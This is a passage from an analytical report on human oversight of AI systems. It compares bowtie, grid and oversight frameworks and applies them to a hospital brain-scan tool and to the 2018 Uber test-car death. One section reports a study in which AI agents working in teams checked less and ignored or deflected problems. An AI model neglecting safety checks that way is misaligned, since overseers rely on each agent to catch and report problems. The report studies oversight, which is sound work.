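The holistic model's purpose in the report is to show how methods at different levels relate to one another. Boardman and McNeish have their own list of measures, which runs from interface design to international regulation. Four of them fit the model's levels as follows, with the air-defence system as the example:

| Level | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
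| Human-machine system | Interface design | The screen shows which sensors support an identification |
| System of systems | Reassessment after engineers connect systems | Engineers repeat their tests when a new radar starts to supply the AI adviser |
| Organisation | Training | Officers practise on cases in which the adviser is wrong |
| Society | Regulation | The law requires that a person be able to refuse the shot |

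Placing the methods on one map makes it easier to notice when one depends on another. Suppose the new radar changes the kind of mistake the adviser makes. The officers have trained on the old mistakes, and the screen may not show that the radar caused the new ones. If departments keep separate checklists, each may still record its work as complete. A team with the map has a reason to ask what the radar changes at the levels above and below, although the map does not supply the answer.

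In a risk bowtie, the four methods would all support a single barrier, the officer's decision, rather than being barriers themselves. The airliner therefore has one defence, though someone who sees methods at four levels may count four. If the officer is asleep, all four methods are useless. A second defence would have to work without the officer, as a lock on the launcher would.

GovConExec and Nordic Defence Sector both describe the model as a way to show how the methods fit together. Neither mentions an experiment with it or a comparison with another diagram. The group therefore seems to have used the model to organise its findings, without testing whether it helps anyone find weaknesses.

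### A grid with no centre

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum proposed a grid for similar measures. Its rows are governance, socio-technical measures (which concern the people and organisations using a system) and engineering, and its columns are before, during and after deployment. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), is about this kind of oversight.

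Boardman and McNeish think the grid may be the most comprehensive framework in the research literature, and they give examples for every box. For example, the legal review of a new weapon is governance before deployment, expert advice on how to use the AI is a socio-technical measure during deployment, and retraining the system on data from the operation is engineering after deployment.

An empty box in the grid shows a specific gap, whereas an empty space in the holistic model could mean several things. If a project has nothing under "socio-technical, after deployment", nobody is investigating accidents or collecting reports of misuse. A full box is weaker evidence, because a training course fills its box even if nobody learned from it.

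### Who watches, and how often

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people who oversee AI. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and covers high-risk uses of AI in general. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign particular people to it and train them. The framework defines their work as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, which covers both halves of a risk bowtie.

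Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to find the AI's mistakes and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct the mistakes while leaving sound results alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone.

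The last is harder than it sounds, because an overseer can correct most of an AI system's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. An overseer corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes but also overturns 60 correct results, leaving 930 cases right. The patients or customers would have been better off without the overseer, but an organisation that counted only the corrected mistakes would not discover this.

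The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the overseers, along with their tools and organisation. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into at least three kinds of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, which a person can stop or change before they do harm.
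- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases, and can lead to retraining the AI or changing the work around it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts.

Compliance oversight is the least clear of these. Its definition refers to real-time monitoring, but in the example, a hospital's compliance officer responds to patients' reports by ordering that the AI be retrained, which could take months. It seems to differ from systemic oversight mainly in the authority behind it.

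### A missed bleed in three schemes

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspicious areas and gives the probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then interprets the scan and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs.

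To compare the schemes, suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the tool was trained on. Each month, ten radiologists read a total of 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. The tool missed 5 of the 100 bleeds with the old scanner and misses 15 with the new one. The radiologists catch four-fifths of the bleeds that the tool misses, so the number that both the tool and the radiologists miss rises from one a month to three.

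In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, the fault is almost invisible to real-time oversight. A radiologist sees about ten bleeds a month. Even with the old scanner, each radiologist would have caught at least one of the tool's mistakes in about a third of all months, so another would not seem unusual. The senior radiologist, who can compare the tool's scores with the final diagnoses for the whole department, would see the misses triple. This is a strong argument for having different people review single cases and totals. The hospital also has to give the senior radiologist time for this review and a way to report the problem to someone who can act on it. The example includes both as parts of the oversight organisation.

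The framework is less helpful for the three patients whom everybody missed. Somebody has to telephone them and bring them back, but real-time oversight acts before harm occurs, and systemic oversight is described as preventing future harm. The definition allows for a recall, because a prompt one would make the harm less severe, but none of the three kinds clearly includes it.

The grid gives the same hospital nine boxes:

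| | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A regulator approves the tool | Hospital policy requires a doctor to read every scan | The hospital reviews whether its policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Radiologists learn the tool's limits | A senior radiologist audits diagnoses | Staff investigate missed bleeds |
| Engineering | Developers test the tool on the old scanner | Software watches for drift | Developers retrain the tool |

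The missing safeguard is easier to find here, because Boardman and McNeish list retesting a changed system under engineering during deployment, and the hospital has no such test. It should have tried the tool on images from the new scanner before relying on its results. With the framework of Gaube and colleagues, the hospital would probably find the fault only after it had affected some patients.

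But the grid does not show who has to act, or whether a warning passes between the drift software and the senior radiologist, even though they are in neighbouring boxes. The columns also suit a military operation better than a hospital, because an operation ends but a hospital keeps using its tool every day. Boardman and McNeish note that the grid can cover either a system's whole life or a single deployment, so the hospital could treat each version of the software, or each new scanner, as a separate deployment.

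In the holistic model, one radiologist looking at one scan with a low score would be at the centre. The scanner, the tool and the image archive form a system of systems, and the cause of the trouble clearly belongs at that level. The organisation's level includes the decision to buy the scanner and the number of scans each radiologist has to read. By using the model, the hospital might therefore notice that the purchasing department never asked the radiologists whether the tool would work with the new scanner.

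However, a map centred on one decision is a poor way to show a fault that appears only across hundreds of scans, because any single low score looks much the same before and after the change. The levels for Earth and space add nothing in this case. The analyst could move the centre to the purchase of the scanner, but would first have to know that the purchase mattered.

Unlike any of these schemes, an ordinary risk bowtie would show which barriers could prevent a harmful event and which could help the hospital recover from it. If the top event were "a patient leaves the hospital with an unreported bleed", the only preventive barriers would be the tool and the radiologist, and the only recovery barrier would be a second reading followed by a recall. If a second radiologist reviewed every scan the next day and found two of the three missed bleeds, the hospital could see how much the extra reading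 helped. The bowtie would not explain why the tool had become worse, and it would show two preventive barriers even if the radiologist had stopped looking carefully at scans with a low score.

### Naming one agent responsible for safety

Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation that spreads oversight across many people must give each of them explicit tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of AI agents, supports this point, although its overseers were not people. It compared single agents with teams made from the same models on software and consulting tasks. The good behaviour that training had produced in a single agent did not automatically carry over to the team.

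Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others, appears to be one reason for the difference. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected the problems they came across. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead, or having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the whole team, restored the standard of a single agent.

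This kind of dependence is easy to overlook in a bowtie. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain problem 90 per cent of the time and always finds it when it checks. Four such agents should all miss it once in 10,000 times if each checks as often as before. But if each checks only 30 per cent of the time because the others are there, all four miss it 24 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 10 per cent for one agent alone. If one of the four is made safety lead and goes back to checking 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate how adding a checker can weaken the ones already there, even when no two share a technical fault.

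The study also gives some support to Boardman and McNeish's concern about systems of systems, because tests of each agent alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers tested only Anthropic's Claude models, which they chose because Anthropic's software for running agents was easy to use, and other models may behave differently. Diffusion of responsibility is well known in people, but a hospital could not assume that naming a safety lead would affect its radiologists in the same way. Once a lead is named, the others may also check even less, and the team then depends heavily on one agent that an attacker could target.

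### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it excludes weapons and other systems that serve only military purposes. Article 14, which partly prompted Gaube and colleagues to write their framework, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

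Most of the six NATO dimensions have a counterpart in these articles. The main exception is time, since Article 14 sets no minimum for how much time an overseer must have. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This is the closest the article comes to prescribing a barrier, and the requirement for separate confirmation at least reflects the risk that two checkers can fail together.

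These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amendment delaying the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 14 is law, but developers do not yet have to comply with it. The brain-scan tool would probably fall under the later date as part of a medical device. Until then, the hospital and the manufacturer would still have to follow the existing rules for medical devices.

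## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death analysed at every level

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to oversee the software and take over in an emergency. The crash is a good test case for the diagrams because investigators documented most levels of it, from the software's changing classifications of Herzberg to the state's rules on testing. The fullest account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not decide who is legally at fault.

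### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. Herzberg was walking from left to right, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The software recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
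| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
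| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, so the sensors were not the main problem. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also not programmed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

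The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and did not brake. Uber had feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the software waited one second while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

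The software could also build up its braking only slowly, by 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that this limit mattered more than the delay. If the software had started to brake at once, then in 1.2 seconds:

speed lost = ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres a second, or 13 km/h

The car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

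The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

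The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious because it seems to subtract the whole braking time from the time to impact, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at a steady speed. Comparing distances instead gives about 2.6 seconds.

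### An ordinary risk bowtie

The hazard is a test vehicle driving itself on a public road, and the top event is its failure to keep its path clear of a person ahead. The analyst needs to fix the moment this happens to determine which barriers come before it. One workable rule is that control is lost when comfortable braking can no longer stop the car in time. At a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car needed about 67 metres to stop, and it was that far from Herzberg about 3.5 seconds before impact. Harder braking could still have prevented harm at that point.

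The threat is a person crossing in front of the car. Uber knew about it, since its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained them with motorised dummies. A full diagram would include other threats, such as a cyclist swerving into the lane. The operator's phone is not a threat, because it does not put anybody in the car's way.

The software and operator can be compared with the two automatic braking systems by asking who or what had to detect, decide and act:

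| Barrier | Side | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving software | Preventive | At 5.6 seconds | Predicted the wrong path | Did not slow down for her |
| Operator takes over | Recovery | At about 1 second | Too late | Steered at 0.02 seconds |
| Uber's emergency braking | Recovery | At 1.2 seconds | Waited, then ruled out hard braking | Began to slow gently |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Recovery | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off |

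The operator belongs on the right side of the bowtie because the car left the bend only about 0.4 seconds before the top event, so even an alert driver would probably have reacted after it. Uber's instructions also support this placement, since Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something.

In principle, the operator could detect a hazard, decide whether to intervene, and act. She had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her, and the streetlights were bright enough. Deciding was difficult because she had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the software was treating a woman with a bicycle as a stationary vehicle. Operators had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake so that they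 could act quickly.

A barrier must also be effective. The operator was looking down for about a third of the trip. This is not a true failure rate, because some glances were short and a driver who is looking at the road can still react too slowly. But it is far above the one-in-ten failure rate assumed for control-room operators at British fuel depots.

Uber's emergency braking used the same classifications and predictions as its driving software, so the two were not independent. Because the classifications and predictions were wrong, the braking had only 1.2 seconds to work. This is a common-cause failure, and a strict analyst would count the braking and the driving software as one barrier.

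Volvo's system had its own radar and camera. Uber's engineers had it switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulations assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged a similar crossing with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

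A reader might therefore count four barriers where the car had two, the driving software and one person.

In the bowtie for Herzberg's death, the one-second delay is a degradation factor because it weakens the emergency braking. It would be a preventive barrier in a bowtie whose top event was "the car brakes violently for no reason". Uber had some reason to consider both bowties, because in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars over the previous 18 months, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of them.

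### From the driver's seat to the state government

The next step is to add the conditions that weakened the operator barrier, and then the conditions behind those. In the table, "finding" means the NTSB reached the conclusion itself, and "inference" means the link goes further than the NTSB's evidence.

| Level | Condition | Link to the crash | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A show was streaming on her phone | She saw Herzberg too late | Finding |
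| Operator | People watch reliable automation less carefully | She was distracted for long periods | Finding, based on general research |
| Company | Supervisors rarely checked the in-car video | Nobody stopped her using the phone | Finding that poor checking contributed |
| Company | Uber had removed the second operator | Nobody in the car could warn her | Finding that this raised the risk; inference that a colleague would have prevented the crash |
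| Company | Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan | Nobody weighed the risks together | Finding that the safety culture contributed; inference about weighing them together |
| State | Arizona did not review test plans | Uber did not have to justify its arrangements | Finding that weak oversight contributed; inference that a review would have changed them |
| Federal government | Safety self-assessments were voluntary | Arizona had little federal help in judging a plan | Finding about the gap; inference that it affected this crash |

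The second row concerns automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. An uneventful record like this encourages people to stop watching. But the operator also deliberately broke a company rule by streaming a show. General research on complacency cannot establish whether this operator would have behaved differently in a less reliable car.

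Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on video using their phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber usually looked at recordings only after somebody had reported a problem, and it kept records only of checks that found a problem, so nobody can work out how common phone use was. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

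Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber replaced this person with the tablet, saying that it made the work simple enough for one operator and let the company run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people. Without a steering wheel or brake pedal, the second employee could not be a separate barrier under the industrial rules, but would have been a safeguard for the first, able to object to the phone or shout a warning. But a colleague busy with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg.

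Arizona's rules depended heavily on the presence of a person. The governor's 2015 order allowed testing as long as somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A March 2018 order required companies to submit a written safety statement for cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had an operator, so Uber did not have to submit one. The state therefore required less information from companies that relied on human oversight, although it had no process for checking whether that oversight worked.

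In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues traced the causes to higher levels. They describe how Uber first planned to test in California, but the state revoked its vehicles' registrations in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in Arizona, probably in the hope of economic growth. They also mention the race to put the first fully autonomous vehicle on the road. These links are plausible, but they rest partly on news reports, and nobody has shown that the race led Uber to remove the second operator.

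Several of Uber's decisions each had a sensible reason. Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking avoided radar interference, the one-second delay avoided false alarms, and the tablet made event logging easier. Together they left the prevention of a crash almost entirely to one operator, whom the company seldom checked. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager but had no background in safety management. Nobody seems to have had the job of noticing the combined effect of these decisions, though the investigation did not establish this.

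### How much could Uber have drawn beforehand?

This diagram is much easier to draw in hindsight, because anyone who knows how Herzberg died also knows which threat to put on the left, which of the software's many features to examine, and which management decisions to place underneath.

Uber could have drawn part of this bowtie a month before the crash. It knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled, and that some operators used their phones. A bowtie with those facts would have shown that safety depended heavily on the operator. It would have been harder to foresee that the software would discard Herzberg's earlier positions when it changed its classification of her. STPA, which examines each command in a control system, might have led a team to ask when the software could fail to brake for a person, but that judgement is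 also made with hindsight.

Uber's accident record would not have pointed to this threat. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier incidents, and no test car had hit a pedestrian in any of them. A team that chose its threats from past incidents might have concentrated on rear-end collisions.

Hindsight is most likely to distort the links at the top. Other companies tested cars in Arizona under the same rules, so the rules alone do not explain why one of Uber's cars killed somebody. An analyst who started from a successful test programme could probably have found weak regulation and commercial pressure there too.

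### The crash in the holistic bow-tie model

In the holistic bow-tie model of Flemisch and colleagues, the centre could be the few seconds in which the operator should have taken over. Her training, the software's design, Uber's staffing and Arizona's policy would be on the left, and the collision and everything people did in response would be on the right. The chapter cites the crash in one sentence as an example of operator complacency and poor controllability, but does not analyse it.

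The model's most useful addition is its account of how a person and a machine cooperate, in which each should monitor the other. In Uber's car, neither could do this properly. The software depended on the operator in an emergency but had no information about where she was looking, although a camera was pointed at her. She depended on the software but could not see what it predicted. An ordinary bowtie puts the software and the operator in separate boxes, which makes it easy to miss how they depend on each other.

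The model can also include what happened after the death, which a risk bowtie would normally leave out. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h. Each car again had two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. The city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick path in the middle of the road with rocks, because the path had looked like a place to walk, although signs directed people to the crosswalk.

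The model does not require barriers, so an analyst could leave out Volvo's brakes without creating a visible gap. The bow-tie shape is also not needed to show mutual observation, since two linked feedback loops, one for the operator and one for the software, would show it just as well.

### The board's recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, addressed to four bodies:

| Body | Recommendation |
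|---|---|
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |
| Arizona | Require applications with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators; have experts review them before the state grants a permit |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator | Require safety self-assessments from developers who test on public roads; evaluate them continuously |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require reviewed applications |

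None of these recommendations is for a particular barrier, largely because Uber had already repaired or restored several. They concern the levels above the car, where an ordinary bowtie is least useful. Most of them fit beneath the operator barrier in a multi-level bowtie, except the recommendation to inform other states, since no other state could have prevented this crash. That recommendation concerns the next company's test programme, which is outside the scope of a diagram built around one top event.

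The application that the board wants developers to submit would resemble a bowtie, because it would have to include both measures to prevent crashes and measures to make them less severe. A reviewer with such an application for Uber's car could have asked what would happen if the operator was not watching the road.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods to find one that a proposed British road-accident investigation body could use. The methods included a bowtie, a fault tree, an AcciMap and the accident-analysis version of STAMP, Leveson's control-based model. The team compared them by how many levels of the road system each covered, how well it matched Rasmussen's principles of accident causation, how methodologically sound it was, and how practical it was to use.

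The AcciMap performed best overall. It linked 39 decisions, actions and events by 19 kinds of actor, and led to 21 possible recommendations. The bowtie covered three of the six levels, fewer than any other method, and four of Rasmussen's seven principles.

That bowtie was a weak example of the method. Its top event was "failure to detect pedestrian", although the radar had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision. The six threats included the disabled Volvo system, the street lighting and the operator's phone, none of which could cause the top event without somebody in the road. The consequences included the suspension of testing and a possible prosecution alongside the collision. A diagram that followed the 2018 industrial guidance would have been clearer and could have included Uber's staffing and supervision at its lower levels, but national policy would still have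 been hard to represent.

The comparison also favoured the AcciMap because two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented it. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good score on his principles is unsurprising. They rated the practical criteria from their own experience, and for most of the methods they found little evidence on whether different analysts would get the same result. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) has since provided defined categories for the factors in an AcciMap, which should make different analysts' maps easier to compare.

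The work also shows how much any diagram depends on its evidence. The team had only the board's short preliminary report and news coverage, and their analysis contains two errors that no choice of method would have corrected. It describes the road as unlit, but according to the final report, the streetlights gave enough light to see Herzberg. It also says that Uber disabled Volvo's brakes to avoid an erratic ride, but the final report gives radar interference and conflicting brake commands as the reasons.

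Even so, the AcciMap led the team to recommend requiring permits for road tests, putting two people in each car and leaving the built-in safety systems on. The first matches what the board asked of Arizona, and the other two match changes Uber made. This agreement is modest evidence that the method leads to sensible advice, but it does not show that a bowtie covering only the lower levels would have missed these points.

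### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

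The operator would have had enough time to brake if she had been watching the road, unlike a driver who gets two seconds' warning and needs five. She chose to stream a show instead. In that sense she could have prevented the collision, and it was fair to hold her partly responsible.

But to brake in time, she had to keep watching the road through a long evening shift while the car did nearly all the driving, and people are poor at this kind of monitoring. Uber had more ways to make the arrangement safe than she did. It could have checked the videos, kept the second operator or solved the radar problem before testing on public roads, as it did afterwards. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the company had more ability and authority than its employee, yet only the employee faced criminal punishment.

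One likely reason is that a criminal case needs an identifiable act by an identifiable defendant. A death is much easier to connect to someone looking at a phone seconds earlier than to a decision to change the staffing of a whole fleet, even if that decision raises the risk on every trip.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures among the contributing factors. The company's failures matter more for prevention, because a replacement operator would have had the same monotonous task, with no colleague in the car, little supervision and no automatic emergency braking to make up for a lapse.
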